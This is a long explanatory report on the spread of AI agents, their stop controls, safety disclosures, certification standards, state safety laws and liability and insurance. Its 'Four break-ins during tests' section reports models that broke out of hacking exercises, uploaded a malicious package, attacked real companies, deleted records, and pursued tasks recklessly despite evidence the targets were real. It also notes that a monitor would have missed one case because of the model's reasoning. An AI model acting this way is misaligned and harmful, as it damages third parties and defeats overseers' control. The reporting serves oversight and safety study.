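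## How AI agents are spreading and what is known of their failures

Historians have at least rough figures for how many boilers were in use and how many exploded, but nobody has either figure for AI agents. Surveys show how many businesses and employees use AI of some kind, and a few developers have described failures in detail.

### Who can see and stop an agent

An AI agent can reach a user by three routes, and the route largely determines who can watch it and who can stop it. The best source on the first two is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, mainly from public information.

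Some developers offer agents of their own. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the company can see the conditions in which the agent runs. The user has to approve sensitive steps such as a purchase, and OpenAI can withdraw the whole product.

Other agents come from businesses that build on a developer's model. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, lets customers create agents by filling in templates, and these agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the model. OpenAI could refuse to serve HubSpot, but that would stop the agents only until HubSpot found another model. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let users choose among models from different companies.

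The third route is an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. If someone runs an agent this way on a private computer, only they can shut it off. The model's developer cannot see what the agent does or take the files back. Few people seem to use this route so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 percent of consumers who used AI used open models. Payment data put the share of businesses below 6 percent too, though such data would miss a firm that downloads a model for free. Open models' share of use has recently grown a lot on low-cost services that route requests between models, which the economists think may be an early sign of wider use.

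Even the person who starts an agent cannot always stop it. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 agents. Four others act on their own and have no documented stop control. On some business platforms, a customer can stop all of its agents at once but not a single one, and two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

Website owners know even less. Six of the agents identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable details that a site could use to recognise them. If an agent damages a site, the owner may never learn that an agent did it.

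### AI use

The Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they use AI. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December the share had reached 25 percent, and it was above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These figures are not comparable with those from before November 2025, when the bureau widened its question to cover any business function.

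The bureau's forecasts include businesses that already use AI, so the 28.2% that expect to use it within six months would be a rise of about three percentage points. Lichtenberg almost certainly misreads the figure as "another 28.2%" of businesses, which would bring the total to more than half.

Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but that these firms had 32 percent of all employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used it. Most firms that used AI used it in three or fewer parts of the business.

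Employees report more use than their employers do. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* figures for August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily. Daily use was 44 percent in technology, 29 percent in finance and no more than 17 percent in seven of the ten industries Gallup covers. Only 49 percent of employees said their organisation had brought in AI, so some probably use it at work without their employer having adopted it. A survey of businesses would miss them, much as the British factory returns missed most of Suffolk's steam engines.

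A British government survey found that the share of businesses using AI had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). The 32 percent figure comes from 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026).

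### Agent use

Most of these people and businesses may never have used an agent. Gallup's survey counts someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email as an AI user, but the chatbot takes no action outside the conversation. Technopolis Group, which helped carry out the British survey of early 2025, reported that agents were the least used kind of AI among businesses that had adopted any.

The best measure of the use of agents specifically in 2026 comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. About a fifth of all respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents that write software.

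These percentages describe the people who answered the survey, and a typical business is much less likely to use agents. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36 percent of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents, who came from 97 countries, worked at organisations with revenues above $1 billion. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with a quarter of American businesses in the Census survey. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. The increase among large organisations is more believable than the percentages themselves, because McKinsey surveyed a similar group each year.

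### What developers publish about safety

The AI Agent Index covers agents on the market at the end of 2025. Its researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could act with little supervision, could handle general tasks, and were either widely used or from a major company. For each agent, they looked for eight safety items, including guardrails, the developer's own safety tests and testing by outsiders. Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 were empty.

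Safety entries were most often empty for agents that businesses build on a platform (66 percent) and least often for chat products (44 percent). The researchers found all eight items only for Anthropic's Claude Code. The table counts some of the gaps they found across the whole Index.

| What the researchers could not find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
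| Any information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A default practice of telling people they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| A clear statement of how the agent treats websites' access rules | 16 |
| Any safety framework | 10 |
| Any guardrails against harmful actions | 9 |

Only four agents had their own safety report. Other developers relied on reports about the underlying model, which contain little about an agent's tools and permissions, although the researchers argue that much of the danger comes from these.

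A developer with an empty entry may still have done the work. The researchers ran no tests of their own. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments. Buyers also cannot tell an untested agent from one whose developer keeps its test results private.

### Four break-ins during tests

The most detailed public account of AI agent failures comes from tests, not ordinary use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a test agent had escaped its closed environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs, and it added a fourth in September.

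All four happened in hacking exercises that an outside company had built. The model had to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products, and nothing in the instructions defined which systems were off limits. Anthropic describes what followed:

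- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
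- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models' written reasoning had often described the internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its view. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model given the same evidence piece by piece were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

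Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had hidden goals or had tried to conceal what they had done. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually kept attacking when researchers reran it from earlier points. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

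McKerchar argued that such cases are mainly containment failures, and Anthropic agrees that closed test environments would have prevented its own four. But a containment failure does not explain a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions.

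Outsiders can check part of this account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to further transcripts and to staff for an initial eight weeks. Before METR began, Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share, about seven months after it happened.

Outsiders have less evidence for judging Anthropic's statement that there were no other cases as serious. The statement is based on a search of 481 million transcripts, in which software flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude itself. The search found the four known incidents again. But Anthropic also reported that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

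Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

### Why there is no failure rate

Nobody keeps a register of agents, and anyone starting one would first have to decide what counts as an agent. Staufer and colleagues declined to choose between competing definitions. The 30 products they cover don't include agents that companies build for internal use, and one online directory lists more than 600. A single product may also run many thousands of times a day, so the number of products is a poor measure of exposure.

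Accidents are also hard to define. The Index lists "known incidents or reported security concerns" for 8 of its 30 agents, a category that covers both harm and weaknesses that could lead to it. Many of the concerns involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent carries them out. Hartford's reports separated boiler explosions from dangerous defects that inspectors found, so readers could tell how many there were of each.

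The choice of denominator matters as much. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs, or one run in about 23,500. With the fourth incident, the total was seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search included much activity unrelated to hacking exercises. Neither rate measures how often agents fail in businesses, where they run with safeguards and are rarely told to attack anything.

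Public databases cannot fill the gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects published reports of harm involving AI of all kinds, largely from the press, and groups those about the same event. It is useful for learning what can go wrong, but it depends on someone noticing an event, recognising that an AI system was involved and making it public. The January break-in could hardly have appeared there before Anthropic found it. A firm whose agent deletes its customer records has little reason to publicise the mistake, and the American state laws that require incident reports apply to large developers. By contrast, from 1882 British boiler owners had to report even explosions that hurt no one.

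## Standards and outside audits for AI agents

As of December 2026, businesses that use AI agents rarely have a legal duty to let outsiders check those agents. Government bodies are still preparing standards for agents, and the most detailed one so far comes from a private company. Three American states have passed AI safety laws, but these apply to the companies that train the largest models, not to most of the firms that use them.

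### Public standards

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency whose AI guidance is voluntary, is mainly responsible for public standards for agents. In February 2026 it launched a programme to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the programme's work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because website operators often cannot tell that a visitor is an agent.

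The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that NIST set deadlines of 9 March for comments on securing agents and 2 April for comments on agent identity. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) dates the initiative's launch to 17 February and lists it as under deliberation.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and who is responsible for what. Outside firms already issue certificates for it. Accreditation bodies in three countries have approved one of these firms, the British company BSI, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The certificate does not cover the behaviour of any particular agent, so a company could have sound policies and still give one agent access to records it does not need. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the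 American audit firm Schellman, describes the certificate as an organisation-wide foundation that a company can supplement with an assessment of a single agent.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. A maker that follows their standards can presume that it has met the law. The European Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the standards were not ready. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the package containing this proposal on 7 May 2026, according to SAIG's *Recertification*.

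The EU AI Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to keep logs and have people oversee the systems, among other duties. But an agent that writes software or books travel will usually fall outside the high-risk list, and the makers of most systems on the list are allowed to do their own assessments.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 specifically for agents. The fullest account is AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The version of AIUC-1 released that month has 51 requirements, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Certification works as follows:

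1. The vendor and its auditor decide which agent to cover. An internal agent with little access to data has fewer requirements to meet than a customer-service agent that handles sensitive data, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps the vendor fill the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent with realistic attacks. It looks for invented facts, data leaks, harmful answers, prompt injection and tool use beyond the agent's authority.
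4. An auditor accredited by AIUC, such as Schellman, BSI or Sensiba, examines the evidence of the vendor's controls and writes a report.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate, which lasts 12 months. Outside testing has to continue at least every three months.

Schellman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The vendor limits the agent to approved payment tools, caps its transactions and logs every use of a tool. A tester then tries to make the agent act outside those limits. The standard makes human approval of sensitive payments optional.

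AIUC also makes it optional for vendors to let users pause, stop or redirect the agent. A vendor could therefore apparently get a certificate for one of the agents in the AI Agent Index that have no documented stop control. Vendors do need a plan for handling failures, and the standard suggests including a way to freeze the system.

### When the model changes

Many vendors build their agents on another company's model, which that company may replace or withdraw. Microsoft warns customers who use hosted models that a poorly planned upgrade can introduce "untested behavior changes". Vendors also adjust their own instructions to the model. Fieldguide, whose agent has the certificate, says constant changes of this kind are the reason for testing every quarter.

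Under AIUC-1, a vendor must list the changes that need formal approval and name a person responsible for approving each one. The suggested list includes choosing a new model, adding or removing safeguards, and any change that moves test scores by about 10 percent. The vendor must run its own tests before it releases such a change. But none of the 51 requirements requires an outside retest at that point, so a new model could run for up to three months before an outsider tests it. If vendors change models at random times, the average wait is about six and a half weeks.

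In its recommendations to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed a stricter approach. After any change of model, model version or safety settings, a bank would have to reassess the affected parts of the system. It would also have to reconsider its approval if the agent no longer fell within the approved limits. The bank could use its own staff for this, provided they were independent of the developers.

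Test results for one version may not carry over to the next. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5. Nobody could have worked out the new rate from tests of the old model, and the next model could take such actions more often.

Even the version that was tested may still fail after passing every trial. If an agent passes *n* independent trials without failing, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*. An agent that passes 1,000 trials could therefore still fail about three times in every 1,000 tasks, or 30 times a day if it handled 10,000 requests a day. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an attacker may try something that the testers did not.

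### Who checks the certifier

Several parts of the AIUC-1 certification process depend on people who benefit when an agent passes. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses the auditor and that audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the vendor has wide discretion over what the certificate covers.

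Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. He compares it to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents failed, but the security firm Mindgard (2026) reports that AIUC earns commission from a partner insurer instead of carrying the full risk.

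Another problem is that AIUC helps the vendor fix its gaps in the second step and then tests whether the fixes work in the third, so it is partly judging its own advice. Schellman avoids this conflict by not advising the companies it audits.

ISO/IEC 42001 has a stronger safeguard, because national accreditation bodies approve its certifiers. AIUC-1 has no equivalent. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, agreed to list AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry of cloud and AI providers, which makes them easier to find. But the alliance contributed to AIUC-1, as did Google Cloud and Cisco, so its approval is not fully independent.

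Zeltser still regards the certificate as useful evidence that someone has tested the agent. He advises buyers to ask which tools and model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results.

### Three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing the same core template. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), sees them as an emerging national standard in practice. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The California and New York entries in the table follow The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

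| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | from 2028 |

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

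The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish basic information about each model, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework and pay for audits.

A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts has no duties under this definition, and neither does a software company that builds agents on someone else's model or a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that all three laws cover only frontier models and the most severe harms. The laws leave deployers free to decide what an agent may access and who monitors it.

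Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under these laws. MultiState says none of them gives private citizens a right to sue, but Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law does not explicitly bar private suits and lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

### What developers have to report

In Illinois, a critical safety incident must fall into one of four categories:

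- someone gains access to a model's files without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

A developer has 72 hours to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

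Under this definition, Anthropic would probably not have had to report any of the four break-ins it disclosed in 2026. As far as anyone knows, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

The Illinois General Assembly exempted developers' reports from the state's freedom of information law, so the public will not have a running count. The state's emergency management agency will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2029.

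*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that NIST run a national AI incident database modelled on the one American pilots use to report safety problems. AIUC also wants companies to adopt a common classification for near misses, which are events that would have caused harm if nobody had caught them in time. Near misses would give investigators many more cases to learn from than disasters alone.

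### The Illinois audits

From January 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from asking companies to describe their risk management to making them show that it works.

The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include following its own framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the Act does not set the threshold, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. A developer could also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The main check on this is that a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

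The rules on independence are stricter than AIUC-1's published requirements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire someone else the next year. The engineers of the German boiler associations drew their salaries from a common fund, so no single owner had this much influence over them.

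Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, though the developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. The developer then publishes the report, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could harm security.

An auditor who finds serious faults cannot stop the company from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company above the $500 million revenue threshold, these penalties are at most 0.2 and 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

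The Act also forbids Illinois cities to regulate frontier models, so no city can replace the state's rules with weaker ones, as St. Louis did for pressure vessels. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer could instead comply by following designated federal requirements if these were equivalent or stricter, including on audits.

### Who could do the audits

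The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but did not name a body to approve the auditors. Audit firms such as Schellman and BSI know how to examine a company's records and controls. METR and the UK AI Security Institute know how to test models, but METR is small and the Institute works for the British government. MultiState notes that the field had about a year and a half to build this expertise before the 2028 start date, and 13 months of that remain.

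The people with this expertise often know one another. According to the author biographies in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, sits on METR's board and was once METR's chief operating officer. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to lead a product team at Anthropic. Some of these links may reflect how few people do this work, and they do not show that anyone's judgement is biased. But a ban on financial interests would not necessarily cover a board seat or a former job. The Illinois auditor has to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, so readers of the report can weigh them.

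CSIS proposes that governments license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check AI systems against auditable standards. Licensing would give the state some of the control that German governments had over the private boiler associations. A verifier that passed unsafe systems could lose its licence. The state would first have to find out about the failures, and CSIS says that its other proposals depend on its incident database.

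CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to let private bodies set public safety standards when voters cannot remove those bodies, but argues that detailed federal laws have often been politically impossible or out of date by the time they passed. American fire codes show a possible compromise. Private organisations, including one that fire insurers founded in 1896, write the codes, but the codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them.

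### Whether early standards lock in bad practice

A standard written early can keep companies following a practice after engineers have found a better one. French boiler makers had no reason to buy stronger iron while the law required the same thickness for every grade. Trout and colleagues expect government rules on AI to become obsolete quickly and argue that markets can adapt faster. But all three authors have worked for AIUC, which sells the market alternative.

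The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks shows how this could happen. The Board suggests logging a model's written reasoning as extra documentation, though according to an annex, this reasoning may not match the steps the model actually took. AIUC objected that such logs could give false assurance, and recommended recording what the agent did, which tools and permissions it used, and who approved its actions. Anthropic's experience supports the objection, since one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because of what the model had written. But the written reasoning helped Anthropic's researchers work out why the models had kept going, so it is worth keeping as a supplement, as AIUC accepts.

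Revising a standard often can help avoid locking in bad practice. AIUC updates AIUC-1 every quarter and has already merged two requirements into others. But certificates issued at different times may mean different things, and a private company can loosen its rules as easily as tighten them. AIUC suggests that each system's assurance record include the version of the criteria used.

Another approach is to require a result and leave the method open. AIUC-1 mostly does this, requiring vendors to prevent unauthorised actions and giving examples of how, but it does not specify how many failures are too many. The Illinois Act also lets developers choose their methods, but it fixes its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the Act until legislators change the threshold.

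Waiting for better knowledge also has a drawback, because companies in Europe have continued to adopt AI while the standards bodies work on the technical detail. An imperfect standard that companies can revise would at least give buyers something to ask for.

### Whether certified agents fail less often

Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. AIUC gave no failure rates for certified agents in its submission, although such figures would have been its strongest argument for outside assurance. Schellman, BSI and CompliancePoint give none in their descriptions of the certificate.

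Such figures would be hard to collect. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry could supply a partial list of certified agents, but there is no such list of uncertified ones, and deployers have no general duty to report failures in either group. Vendors that pay for a certificate are also probably more careful already, as witnesses told Parliament in 1870 about owners who paid for boiler inspection. A fairer test would follow the same agents before and after certification and count failures the same way throughout.

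## Liability and insurance for AI agents

The European Commission proposed a special liability law for AI in September 2022 and formally withdrew it in July 2025, according to CSIS. Most courts therefore apply ordinary contract, negligence and product law to AI agents, and these rules often leave the loss with the firm that deployed the agent. Insurers could cover part of that loss, but many are preparing to exclude AI from their standard policies.

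### Claims against deployers

A firm is usually responsible for what its agent does in its name. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC staff, cites an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars.

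California has barred a similar defence by statute. Since 1 January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not impose strict liability. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

An injured party that had no contract with the deployer usually has to prove negligence. One test American courts use, the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a firm could pay $1,500 a year for an employee to approve every deletion its agent proposes, and a wrong deletion would cost another business $50,000. Under the formula, the firm is negligent if it skips the approvals when the yearly chance of a wrong deletion is above 3 percent. Nobody has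 measured such rates for agents in ordinary use, so the two sides would have to argue about the rate. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look for guidance in NIST's voluntary AI risk framework.

### Claims against developers

Developers usually sell software "as is" and disclaim liability in the contract. Makers of physical products once did the same, until American courts stopped enforcing their disclaimers in the mid-twentieth century, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Courts still generally enforce such disclaimers for software.

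A disclaimer binds only the customer who accepted it. When an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had no contract, so no clause capped what OpenAI might owe or obliged it to pay. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agent's actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but CSIS reported that OpenAI had not agreed.

Outsiders can sue a developer for negligence or try a product liability claim, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In Britain, AI mostly does not count as a product, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute study that CSIS cites.

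The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Makers cannot avoid this liability by contract, and a court can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one.

These rules would help a person whom an agent injured or whose private files it destroyed. But companies cannot claim under the directive, and it does not cover property or data used only for business. Most of the mistakes a business agent is likely to make, such as a wrong order or payment, therefore fall outside it. The directive also exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor quoted by CSIS, expects little change because the new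 directive keeps the main limits of the 1985 one, which produced few successful claims.

Some legal scholars want companies to pay for all the harm their products cause. Mark Geistfeld, in an abstract posted by LexBlog, objects that many victims already have health or other insurance, so customers would pay for the same cover again through higher prices. He adds that the gain in safety might not be worth the cost.

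### One wrong cancellation

Suppose a small furniture maker pays a software vendor $6,000 a year for a purchasing agent that runs on another company's model. The agent misreads a stock list and cancels an $80,000 order for oak from a sawmill. The sawmill has already cut the wood to size and can resell it for only $50,000, so it loses $30,000. The furniture maker loses $20,000 while its workshop stands idle.

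1. The sawmill sues the furniture maker for breach of contract. It does not have to prove carelessness, and unless the contract allowed a late cancellation, it recovers its $30,000.
2. The furniture maker turns to the vendor, whose terms cap its liability at the last 12 months' fees, or $6,000. Such terms often exclude indirect losses as well, a practice that Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, say leaves users with losses nobody compensates. The idle workshop would probably count as one.
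3. The vendor tries to recover its $6,000 from the model developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. CSIS reports that other developers offer similar terms, typically with no promise about how well the model performs. The vendor may have paid enough in fees for the cap not to matter, but without such a promise it will struggle to show that the developer broke the contract.

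| | Loss before any claims | Loss after all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | $30,000 | $0 |
| Furniture maker | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| Software vendor | $0 | $6,000 |
| Model developer | $0 | $0 |

The furniture maker ends up with 88 percent of the loss, and if it goes bankrupt, the sawmill bears most of its own loss. The sawmill could try suing the vendor or the developer directly, but courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses to a party that has no contract with the defendant. California's statute would not help the sawmill much, because the furniture maker is already liable under its promise to buy the wood.

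The furniture maker would recover even less if it had used a free agent, because it would have no vendor to claim against. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes one such agent, OpenClaw, which is open source, runs on the user's own computer, and can read email and execute commands.

CSIS says even large customers routinely accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of companies sell the leading models. Developers do commonly protect customers against copyright and other intellectual property claims.

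### How insurers are excluding AI

Most policies that might cover an agent's mistakes were written without AI in mind. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026. The insurer has charged nothing for the risk, and the customer may not learn whether the policy covers a mistake until a claim is in dispute.

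The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them three exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy mainly to cover claims for injury and property damage. ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content, which covers both chatbots and agents. In July it confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

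More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and regulators have approved over 80 percent of the requests. CSIS lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among the insurers filing. Trout and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance. An insurer with approval may not have put the exclusion in its policies, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so.

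W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer using this wording could refuse a claim because the other side's lawyer alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in each type of policy, which could leave a business with several policies and no cover for a particular loss. These gaps between policies are a better guide to the problem than the number of exclusions. A table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, sets 14 AI risks against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded", but many of the 90 were never likely to be covered. For example, no buyer expects a policy for workplace discrimination claims to cover a patent dispute.

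The furniture maker could be in this position. General liability insurance would not normally pay for a cancelled order. Its cyber policy might not pay either, because nobody broke into its systems. Some policies may also define a "user" as an employee or contractor, which would exclude an agent.

### Policies that cover agents

A few companies sell cover that names AI explicitly.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
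|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | AI that falls short of an agreed accuracy or error rate | Munich Re and the customer set the target |
| AXA XL, since October 2024 | Data poisoning, infringement, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only firms developing or deploying their own generative models |
| Armilla | Errors, poor performance, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Losses caused by certified agents | Up to $50 million, with tests every quarter |
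| Testudo, since January 2026 | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium and large firms |

AIUC ties its cover most closely to testing, because an agent must meet its AIUC-1 standard before it can be covered. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). The voice-software company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

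Published accounts of these policies give limits but not prices. For comparison, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the yearly price of cyber insurance at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the policy's limit. Insurance against claims that a technology product failed costs 0.3 to 3 percent. At those rates, $1 million of this second kind of insurance would cost $3,000 to $30,000 a year, or half to five times what the furniture maker pays for its agent.

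Uptake is also unclear. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 business insurance buyers, more than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it, but some may not buy it. Trout and colleagues want American regulators to make insurers report their AI policies separately, as insurers already do for cyber policies.

The new policies may also exclude one of the most likely causes of loss. Three companies supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses use, so Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including facts it makes up. A policy written on this advice would pay the furniture maker nothing if the model misread the stock list, but it might pay if the vendor had set the agent up badly. Trout and colleagues admit that these causes are often impossible to tell apart without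 good logs.

### The case for insurers as regulators

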